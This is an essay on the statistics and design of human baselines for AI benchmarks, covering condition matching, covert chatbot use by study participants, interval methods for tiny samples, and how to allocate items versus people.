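*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the model. An exact match is rarely possible, so it helps to know whether each difference favours the people or the model.

A model usually gets written instructions and can refer to them throughout. The participants in the *GAIN* study got the same text as the models. Extra explanations, or a chance to ask the researcher questions, would give people an advantage. Instructions can greatly affect scores. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) tested image-editing models on worksheets that they had to solve by drawing the answers in red. On five kinds of task, Google's Nano Banana Pro met a strict standard about 88% of the time with proper instructions, and 2.4% of the time with only the prompt "Edit the image."

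Some prompts also contain worked examples. If the participants and the model get different numbers of examples, the side with more has an advantage, especially when the task is to discover the rule.

Models rarely face a time limit, although developers often limit how much text they may produce. A tight time limit lowers people's scores on problems they could solve with more time. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts hours, about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists working in teams solved 35% between them in four and a half hours. A longer session might have produced a higher score.

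Models that reason before answering write out their working and can look back at it. The nearest equivalent for people is pen and paper. Without notes, people have to keep intermediate results in their heads, and they do better on some memory tasks when they can see their past moves. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. If only the people or only the models can search the web or run code, the test partly measures access to tools.

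A model that starts each item in a new conversation gets no feedback on its previous answers. Giving people feedback after each item would favour them, so it is better to share their results at the end of the test.

Participants' pay has no counterpart for a model. A flat fee pays the same for careless and careful answers, while a bonus for correct answers encourages effort. Higher pay may also attract people who cheat. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used ChatGPT more often in better-paid studies.

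The number of attempts can make a large difference to scores. Crowd workers averaged 77% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. A panel scored 98%, with a puzzle counted as solved if at least two people solved one or more parts of it within two attempts. Because the panel's score combines the results of several people with up to two attempts each, it is not a fair comparison for a model's single attempt.

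People and models often enter their answers through different interfaces. In *GAIN*, participants pressed a button, while the models had to write their choice in JSON, a structured text format. A model can therefore lose points for a formatting error that a person pressing a button could not make.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

The worksheet study shows how much the interface and the scoring rule can matter. Sugiyama and colleagues checked that people could solve their tasks by giving four unpaid volunteers, one of them an author, 110 items each. The volunteers clicked or typed their answers, so they could not damage the worksheet, whereas the models had to return the whole image with everything else unchanged. Nano Banana Pro put the right answer in the right place in 53.0% of its outputs, and 48.7% of its outputs did so while leaving the rest of the worksheet intact. The older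 editor InstructPix2Pix failed every time, partly because all its images were half the required width and height.

The volunteers gave 440 answers, of which 96.1% were correct under a strict rule and 99.8% under a loose one. The whole difference came from one task, in which people had to mark every dot. All 40 answers to that task passed the loose rule, but only 24 (60%) passed the strict one. On the other ten tasks, people made one error in 400 answers.

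For the models' drawings on this task, the strict rule required each circle to be within 22 pixels of its proper position and allowed no extra circles. The loose rule allowed 36 pixels and one extra circle. If the rules for people's answers differed in the same way, the volunteers found the dots but marked some imprecisely. A paper that reported only the strict score of 60% would then wrongly suggest that many people couldn't find the dots.

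Sugiyama and colleagues call this a solvability check and say it is not a human baseline for image editing. That description is right because the group was small and used a different interface.

Free-text answers create another problem, because someone has to decide which are correct. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, asked 350 people to check the marking of 840 free-text answers that models had given in an earlier study. A mark counted as an error only if at least 80% of the raters disagreed with it. By this standard, the original markers had wrongly rejected 191 answers and wrongly accepted 54, so their marking made the models look worse than they were.

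### Rereading the text in a comprehension test

The main dispute between these two studies is about the human baseline. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people understood short English statements better than language models did, and that human accuracy was 90%. In a typical item, Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed them both, and the question was whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer was no, because the text didn't mention anyone kissing her.

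Rakshit and colleagues suspected that people had scored so well because they could look back at the statements after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 people on Prolific. Half saw the statements and the question together and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, and scored 73.0%.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives scores of 76% for Falcon-180B and 81% for GPT-4. Both models therefore scored below people who could reread the statements and above people who could not. The newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered everything correctly, beating people in both conditions.

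Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because people normally hear or read language once, in order, but they concede that models have access to the whole text while answering. The version with rereading is therefore better for comparing people and models under equal conditions, and in it people score higher than the older models. The version without rereading is more useful for studying everyday comprehension.

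Even with rereading, people scored almost five percentage points lower than in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the original average included two very easy attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red. But these made up only 5% of the trials, so even if everyone had answered them correctly, leaving them out would lower the original score only from 90% to about 89.5%. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as different participants.

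Both groups also made more errors on the 40% of test items about actions that are usually mutual, such as kissing or hugging. People who assumed that someone had kissed Mary back lost the point, so the scores reflect both how well people understood the sentences and how willing they were to ignore a natural inference.

### Participants who secretly use a language model

If participants secretly ask a chatbot for answers, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's performance. Sehgal and colleagues measured how often this happens by linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their Prolific records. The participants had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 68% of them had used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true rate could be higher, because many of the participants also used other AI services, whose records the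 researchers did not have.

Participants in puzzle studies may be more likely than average to use AI, since AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably didn't write themselves. These people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 93rd percentile.

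If 1% of people use AI to answer test items, a pilot with 15 participants has a 14% chance of including at least one who does. The chance rises to 76% if the rate is 9%. When only three people answer each item, each participant who uses AI provides a third of the data for every item they see.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested ways to detect and discourage AI use with 250 people in mid-2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open question. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online work. Across both sites, 67.4% of flagged participants answered a simple multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some flagged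 participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly, so covert AI use can also lower a baseline.

Attempts to discourage AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific users to agree not to use AI, they flagged none of 50 participants for AI use, compared with four of 50 without the request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, as 29.4% of the participants gave useless answers and at least 27.5% may still have used AI.

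*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, warns that telling people not to use AI may give them the idea. Xu and Malkin still recommend asking participants not to use it, and asking them at the end whether they did. The request takes little effort and makes the rule clear, but it needs some kind of check. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions that broke an explicit ban and already had a payment decision, and the workers were paid for all 60.

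Software that completes a study without a person is still uncommon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 that a study had flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot inspect. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that no single check reliably caught all nine programs tested, and that free-text answers best distinguished them from people.

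Most puzzle answers are a letter, a number or a click, which leaves little evidence of whether a participant used AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved answers of this kind, and Prolific's detector for AI-written answers screens only open questions. Asking participants to explain briefly how they solved an item would provide some text to examine. With ten or fifteen people, researchers can also watch them work, in person or through a shared screen. Testing in person limits the sample to people who live nearby, so researchers may have to accept a narrower reference population to get answers they can trust.

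## What three to ten answers to one item can show

Suppose three people answer one item independently and all get it right. The observed success rate is 100%, but the true rate, the share of the reference population who would solve the item under the same conditions, could be much lower. If 70% of the population can solve the item, three people picked at random will all solve it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

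### Intervals for a single item

Most textbooks start with the normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval. If x of n people are right and p = x/n, the 95% limits are

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root estimates how much p would vary from one group of n people to another. At three out of three, p is 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. At two out of three, the interval runs from 13% to 120%.

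The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids both problems. It takes each possible true rate in turn, works out how much results would vary if that rate were correct, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For three out of three, this gives (4.92 ± 1.92) / 6.84, or 44% to 100%. For two out of three, it gives 21% to 94%.

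The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities without approximation. If x of n people answer correctly, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the true rate at which x or more right answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would have that probability. These limits are the 2.5% point of the beta distribution Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x), which most statistics software can compute. When everyone is right, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 29% for three people.

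A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before anyone answered. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after x correct answers out of n, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% point to its 97.5% point, which is 40% to 99% for three out of three. The posterior's average is (x + 1)/(n + 2), so after three correct answers out of three, the chance that a fourth person solves the item is 80%.

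| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% | 9% to 99% | 19% to 93% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% | 22% to 88% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
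| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% | 39% to 89% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 88% to 100% | 89% to 99.9% |
| 20 of 30 | 50% to 84% | 49% to 81% | 47% to 83% | 49% to 81% |

With 20 of 30 answers right, the choice of method hardly affects the range. With three people it matters more, but every usable method gives a very wide range. When seven of ten people are right, the range is still about 50 percentage points wide.

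### Which intervals keep their promise

An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true rate, and for a 95% interval it should be about 95%. Researchers measure coverage by simulating data from a true rate they have chosen and counting how often the interval contains that rate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) The paper drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which makes 80,000 datasets. It repeated this exercise five times.

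The normal interval contained the true rate less often than its nominal 95% at every sample size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed answers many times and records how much their average varies, also did badly in small samples. When all three of three answers are right, it gives an interval of zero width, as the normal interval does, because every redrawn answer is also right. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

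With three answers, coverage can be calculated exactly. If 80% of people can solve an item, three people will be all right or all wrong 52% of the time. The normal interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate, so its coverage is only 48%. The Wilson interval includes 80% whenever at least two people are right, which happens 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible true rates, its coverage is about 96%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for repeated runs of AI agents and says it performs well with as few as three runs. The average supports that claim, but coverage is lower at some true rates. If the true rate is just above 94%, the interval includes it only when all three people are right, and coverage drops to 83%.

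Such dips occur because x can only be a whole number. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed how erratic the normal interval's coverage can be. When the true rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 answers and 90.4% with 18. With 100 answers, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. For 40 answers or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative", but it still suits researchers who need a guarantee that coverage never falls below 95%.

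Later simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) support this. In samples of 10 to 250, the normal interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals were more accurate.

For a single item in a pilot, a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% is more useful than no interval, because it shows readers how little three answers establish. Some statisticians would rather report nothing for very small samples. The software that Arawjo (2026) presents in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* chooses a suitable interval automatically, but prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says that the analysis needed a cutoff somewhere and that simulations only loosely informed the choice of 15. Such a minimum is sensible for software that ranks models.

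### Ruling out lucky guesses

One unaided solution proves that an item is solvable, unless the person guessed. Guessing is very unlikely to solve a sliding puzzle that takes 20 correct moves. For multiple-choice items, the chance of a correct guess depends on the number of options.

| Chance under pure guessing | Yes or no | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three people right | 88% | 58% | 42% |
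| At least two of three right | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| All three right | 12.5% (1 in 8) | 1.6% (1 in 64) | 0.5% (1 in 216) |

One right answer out of three is almost no evidence that a multiple-choice item is solvable, because that person could easily have guessed. Three out of three is good evidence if the item has six options but poor evidence if it is a yes-or-no item. With ten people, at least nine must be right on a yes-or-no item, or five on a six-option item, for the chance of doing that well by guessing to be under 5%.

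The risk also grows with the number of items. If people guessed on all 15 items in the example, at least one item would get three right answers in 87% of pilots with yes-or-no questions and in 7% of pilots with six-option questions.

These figures hold only if people who don't know the answer pick evenly and independently among the options. A badly written item can make one option stand out. If that option is correct, three people can choose it without solving the item, and the chance of three right answers is much higher than 1 in 216. Asking people for a short explanation guards against this better than any calculation.

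Developers can also make guessing harder by asking for several things at once. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical rules, an answer can have several fields, and the chance of guessing the whole answer is the product of the chances for each field. For a yes-or-no field and a five-option field, the chance is 1/2 × 1/5, or one in ten. A field that requires a number or free text counts as impossible to guess.

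The benchmark also reports a score adjusted for chance, (correct − chance)/(1 − chance), averaged over the items. Someone who guesses every answer scores about zero, and someone who is always right scores 100%. The adjustment magnifies the noise in a small pilot. If two out of three answers to a yes-or-no item are right, the adjusted score is 33%, and the Wilson interval of 21% to 94% becomes −58% to 88%, which is twice as wide.

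### When nobody fails

Researchers may want to say that practically everyone can solve an item. For that they need an upper bound on the failure rate, f. If n people all succeed, the probability of that result is (1 − f)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When everyone tested answers an item correctly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one-sided, because the true rate can't be lower than the observed zero. With three people the bound is 63%, so more than half of the population could fail the item. The bound falls to 45% with five people, 26% with ten, and 9.5% with 30. The Clopper-Pearson interval for three out of three extends to 71%, because it reserves 2.5% for each side instead of 5% for one. The quick approximation 3/n gives 10% for 30 people but is useless for three, where it gives 100%.

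The upper bound on the failure rate falls below 10% only when at least 29 people answer the item without a failure, and below 5% only when at least 59 do. A pilot with three people per item therefore can't show that an item is easy for everyone, even if all three answer correctly.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody succeeds. If three people all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 63%, and if half the population can solve an item, three people will all fail it one time in eight. Deleting every item that nobody in the pilot solved would therefore discard some good ones. *AusClinBench* applies a similar rule to models, treating any item that no tested model gets right as unclear and excluding it from the score. As noted in the benchmark's documentation, the result depends on which models were tested, and this dependence would be much stronger with three people. Researchers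 can reread an item that nobody solved and try it on a few more people before deciding whether to delete it.

### Three people against a model

Suppose three people solve an item and a model fails it in three separate runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if people and the model were equally likely to succeed, treating the total of three right answers out of six as fixed. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six attempts are right, and only one of them gives all three to the people. The opposite result would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. No split is more extreme than 3 to 0, so a comparison of three people with three runs can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. A comparison of four people with four runs can, because a split of 4 to 0 gives 2/70, or about 0.03.

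Fisher's test is known to be conservative with small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it for comparing two models were too wide, and with three questions per model 43.5% were infinite. Barnard's test lets the total number of right answers vary. It finds the common success rate that makes the split most likely, here 50%, and gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5^6, or 0.03, for the same six attempts. Statisticians have argued about the two approaches since the 1940s.

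Bowyer and colleagues prefer to compute the probability that one success rate is higher than the other. With the flat prior used above for each rate, the probability that people do better than the model on this item is 69/70, or 98.6%. The same data give a p-value of 0.10, which sounds far less convincing. When the conclusion depends this much on the method, collecting more data is better than searching for the most favourable test.

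Running the model more times usually costs little. If the model fails ten times out of ten while three people succeed, Fisher's p-value is 0.003. With 100 failures it is about 0.000006. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that people in the reference population are more likely than the model to solve this item, but it could be the only item of its kind that the model can't solve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that further runs make each task's average more precise without reducing the differences between tasks. More model runs also don't narrow the estimate for people, whose success rate could still be anywhere from 44% to 100%. If the model's settings make it produce the same answer every time, 100 runs contain no more information than one.

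A common shortcut is to check whether the model's score falls outside the human interval. *HUME* (2025), which compares people with models on tasks such as classifying texts and judging their similarity, does this with human samples of 20 to 50. It uses Wilson intervals for classification accuracy, and models fall outside the human interval on 14 of its 26 combinations of task and language. The shortcut ignores uncertainty in the model's score, which is reasonable after 100 runs but can mislead after three. A model that succeeds in 30 of 100 runs is outside the human interval of 44% to 100%, and the difference is also significant by Fisher's test (p = 0.03). A model that succeeds in one of three runs is outside the interval too, at 33%, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.40.

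### A smooth decline over five levels

With only a few answers per item, a chart of success by difficulty level can appear to show a decline when the data are also consistent with no decline. Suppose a pilot has one item at each of five levels and three answers per item, of which 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 are right. The chart falls from 100% to 33%, but the Wilson interval is 44% to 100% for the easiest item and 6% to 79% for the hardest. A flat line at 73%, the average of all 15 answers, passes through all five intervals.

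Neat declines also turn up by chance. If all five items are equally hard, with a true success rate of 50%, the counts will still fall at least once and never rise in about 7% of pilots. With three formats, the chance that at least one shows such a decline is 19%.

A real decline often produces uneven counts. If the true rates are 80%, 65%, 50%, 35% and 20%, only 34% of pilots will produce counts that never rise. In the rest, at least one item will seem easier than the one before it. Counts that never rise are therefore about five times as likely when difficulty increases this steeply as when it doesn't increase at all. That is some evidence that difficulty increases, but it should not persuade a researcher who already doubted the levels. A single reversal is equally weak evidence that the levels are in the wrong order.

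True curves need not be smooth either. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of generated reasoning puzzles, varies how much of each puzzle is distracting material. As that share rose, model accuracy fell and then recovered, with enough trials to make the intervals narrow. Nobody could tell this U-shape from noise with only three answers per level.

### What pooling over levels gains and assumes

Researchers can estimate average accuracy more precisely by analysing the 15 answers together. In the example, 11 of the 15 are right, and the Wilson interval for the average is 48% to 89%, much narrower than the interval for any single item. But this interval applies only to the average across the five levels, weighted equally, and not to level 1 or level 5 separately. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which holds if 15 different people gave them but not if the same three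 people answered every level.

Pooling the answers also makes it possible to test for a decline. A trend test measures how strongly the right answers are concentrated at the easier levels and compares this with random shuffles of the 11 right and four wrong answers among the 15 places. A decline at least as steep as 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 appears in 3.5% of shuffles, so the two-sided p-value is 0.07. For the steeper sequence 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, the p-value is 0.004, which would be strong evidence that the success rates for the five items differ in the expected direction. No pair of neighbouring levels could support that conclusion on its own. The test gains this power by treating the steps between levels as equal and testing only for an overall slope. It can't show that each level is harder than the last, or whether the items are typical of their levels.

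A hierarchical model is a compromise between analysing items separately and averaging them all. It assumes that the items' true rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the answers, and pulls each item's estimate towards the group average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to steady the estimates for tasks with few questions. If the common distribution is Beta(3, 2), which has an average of 60%, the model treats every item as if it already had three right answers and two wrong ones. When three people answer each item, an item that all of them solve gets an estimate of 6/8, or 75%, and an item that none of them solves gets 3/8, or 38%.

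The model's estimate therefore remains uncertain even after a perfect result. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) relies on this when it uses a few pilot runs to decide which tasks need more. A task with only successes so far still has some estimated variance, so it can receive further runs. The gains can be large when there are many tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a related method with five trials per task closely matched summary results based on 80 trials per task.

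That success depends on having many tasks from which to estimate the common distribution. Five items with three answers each are too few to show how widely true rates vary, so the result would depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Even if they knew that the common distribution was Beta(3, 2), the interval for an item with three right answers out of three would be 42% to 96%, only slightly narrower than the 40% to 99% without pooling.

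The simplest hierarchical model also treats all items as interchangeable before anyone answers them, even though the developers expect level 5 to be harder than level 1. It pulls the estimates for both levels towards the same average, which shrinks the difference that the pilot is supposed to detect. A better model would include the level as a predictor, but it would have to assume a shape for the decline in accuracy as the level rises.

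Answers to the same item or from the same person need a model that accounts for the grouping. Bowyer and colleagues simulated sets of questions about the same text, where some texts are easier than others. Normal and Wilson intervals contained the true value less often than they should because they are calculated as if all questions were independent. A standard clustering correction did not fix this for the normal interval in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each text kept the intended coverage at every sample size.

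## Why more participants cannot make up for too few items

If 300 people answer the one item that represents level 5 in a pilot, the researchers learn almost exactly how hard that item is. They learn much less about level 5, because another item at that level could be far easier or harder. A confidence interval for a single item, such as the Wilson interval, doesn't account for this variation between items.

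### The variance of a level's average score

Suppose researchers draw I items at random from all those that could exist at a level, and P people at random from the reference population. The people give A answers in total, spread evenly over the items. If the researchers repeated the study with new items and new people, the average score would vary from one repetition to the next. The variance of that average is

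item variance / I + participant variance / P + remainder / A

The remainder covers lapses, lucky guesses and cases where a particular person finds a particular item easy. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

For example, people might solve 60% of a level's items on average. The items' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, so nearly two-thirds of them are between 40% and 80%. People's success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between items account for 0.04 of this and differences between people for 0.0225, which leaves 0.1775. With one item and three people, the variance of the average is 0.04 + 0.0225/3 + 0.1775/3 = 0.107, and the standard error is 0.33.

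| Design for one level | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 3 people | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 items, 1 person each | 3 | 0.28 |
| 1 item, 30 people | 30 | 0.22 |
| 1 item, unlimited people | unlimited | 0.20 |
| 3 items, 3 different people each | 9 | 0.19 |
| 10 items, the same 3 people for all | 30 | 0.13 |
| 10 items, 3 different people each | 30 | 0.10 |
| 30 items, 1 person each | 30 | 0.09 |

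With one item, ten times as many people reduce the standard error only from 0.33 to 0.22, and no number of people can bring it below 0.20. Nine answers spread over three items give a standard error below 0.20.

The item standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real items can vary more. Three people tried each of the 200 Dutch word puzzles, and nobody solved 43 of them. The overall success rate was 54%, so if the puzzles had been equally hard, only about 20 would have gone unsolved by chance. The difference suggests an item standard deviation of nearly 0.3.

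With a single item per level, adding people can make the reported interval more misleading. If the items' success rates follow the Beta(3, 2) distribution, which has the average and spread used here, a 95% Wilson interval from one item contains the level's average 89% of the time with three people, 56% with 30, and 19% with 300. Adding people narrows the interval around that item's success rate, which is usually somewhat above or below the level's average.

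Having too few items also makes comparisons between levels unreliable. Suppose level 5 is on average 15 percentage points harder than level 4, and each level is represented by one item. If item difficulty varies as much as in the example, the level 5 item will be the easier of the two about 30% of the time. In those cases, testing more people would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong order. They couldn't detect the error from the data, because any difference between two single items could come from the levels or from peculiarities of the items. For instance, a sliding puzzle that needs many moves may be easy because each move is obvious.

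In the 15-item pilot, the developers could reduce this problem without more volunteers by collecting each level's three answers on three different items instead of one. The standard error for a level would fall from 0.33 to 0.28, and the Wilson interval would apply to the level because every answer would come from a different person and a different item. However, each item would get only one answer, so a wrong answer could mean a faulty item or a weak volunteer. Developers who generate puzzles by program can make the extra items with little work, but those who write them by hand may prefer to check 15 items properly.

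### Clark's argument and the ceiling on power

Psychologists faced the same problem in research on language. In a typical experiment, people respond to two kinds of words. The researcher averages each person's responses to each kind, then tests the difference across people. A significant result suggests that new people would show the same difference with the same words, but it doesn't show that the difference would hold for other words of those kinds. Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that the analysis has to allow for both, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) recount in *Random effects structure in mixed-effects models*.

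Clark proposed a test that combines two ordinary ones. The first, F1, compares the effect with its variation across people, and the second, F2, compares it with its variation across items. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

With about 40 people and 40 items, an F1 or F2 of 6 is significant on its own. If both are 6, min F′ is only 3, which is not significant. Many researchers thought min F′ was too strict and required only that F1 and F2 each be significant. Barr and colleagues found that this convention produces too many false positives when effects vary across people and items, and that larger samples make the problem worse.

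In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that F1 or F2 alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. With a 5% threshold, such a test would report a nonexistent difference at least half the time. They also found that min F′ is too conservative when items vary little.

The practice continued despite the warnings. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), researchers seldom account for the sampling of items in their analysis. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, suggest that many failed replications in psychology stem from this mistake. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation among people and among items together.

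Too few items also limit a study's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, as the number of participants grows, power usually approaches a maximum below 100%. This maximum depends on the items and may be low.

In the running example, if two levels differ by 15 percentage points and each has ten items, the item variance alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/10), or 0.09. Even with unlimited participants, a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the difference only about 39% of the time. That maximum detection rate is 22% with five items per level and 83% with 30. These figures assume that the researchers already know how much items vary. If they have to estimate that from the same few items, the maximum is lower.

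The argument so far treats the items as a random sample, which the methodology blog Data Colada disputes. It criticises earlier advice for recommending dozens or even hundreds of items while paying little attention to how researchers choose them, and argues that they should choose items that can show whether an effect has the cause they propose. The objection is fair for many psychology experiments, where someone picks a few photographs or stories by hand. It has less force for a puzzle benchmark with a generator, since the developers can draw items at random from everything the program would produce at a given level. For hand-written items, the formula is only a rough guide, and choosing items carefully may matter more than having many of them.

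The same reasoning applies to repeating a pilot. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new participants and new but comparable items, often more of them. If a second pilot reused the same 15 items, it could closely reproduce the first pilot's scores and still misrepresent the levels.

### Dividing a budget between items and people

If the total number of answers is fixed and every answer comes from a different person, collecting one answer per item gives the most precise estimate of a level's average. Spreading the answers over more items shrinks the first term of the formula and leaves the other two unchanged. More answers per item are useful when researchers want to learn about the items themselves, for example to find those that nobody can solve.

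*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google research on a related problem. The researchers simulated studies that compare two models with human ratings, varying the number of items and the number of raters per item, from one to 500. The simulations drew on real data such as 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety.

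The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when measuring how often a model agreed with the majority of raters. Capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. With a good division, a total of about 1,000 ratings could be enough for reproducible results.

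Other work on ratings reaches different conclusions about whether to use more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating for each of n documents with studies that collected two ratings for each of n/2 documents. The single-rating studies gave consistently more stable rankings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could be the better use of a fixed budget.

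These results don't transfer directly to puzzles. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and the benchmark is partly meant to capture that disagreement. A program can check the solution to a sliding puzzle, so if two of three people solve it, the benchmark doesn't need to represent the third person's view. The recommendation to use more than ten raters is therefore no reason to collect ten answers to every puzzle. The result for majority agreement is closer to the problem of estimating a level's average.

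A later study is more directly relevant because it concerns people who answer several items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that model each rater's habits across items with simulations that treat each item's ratings as coming from new people. Modeling the raters' habits led to higher p-values and larger budgets. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data. Analyses that ignore who gave which answer can therefore make a study look more reliable than it is.

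### A neuropsychological benchmark with 11 and 9 participants

A small group of participants can contribute a lot to a benchmark, but their results need careful interpretation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use to measure specific mental abilities. They recruited adults through an open call and paid them the local minimum wage. Eleven people aged 18 to 29 took the first two tests, and nine aged 18 to 31 took the third.

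In the first test, participants search for a token by opening boxes one at a time. Once they find it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, and the search continues until every box has held it. The easy version has eight boxes and one kind of token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by 1 − (errors / valid guesses). Errors are avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box already found empty.

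In the second test, participants match a card to one of four others by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. They learn only whether each match was right, and the rule changes without warning after five right matches in a row. For each completed rule, the score is five divided by the number of guesses it took, so a person who makes one wrong guess before five right ones gets 5/6, or 0.83. Unfinished rules score zero.

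Models received a record of all earlier moves at every turn. People normally take these tests from memory, so the researchers tested people with and without such a record, and allowed no notes in either condition.

| Test and version | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, text, easy | 0.929 | 0.993 |
| Boxes, text, hard | 0.838 | 0.970 |
| Boxes, image and text, easy | 0.938 | 1.000 |
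| Boxes, image and text, hard | 0.845 | 0.976 |
| Boxes, image only, easy | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| Boxes, image only, hard | 0.891 | 0.957 |
| Cards, text, easy | 0.815 | 0.859 |
| Cards, text, hard | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Cards, image, easy | 0.786 | 0.855 |
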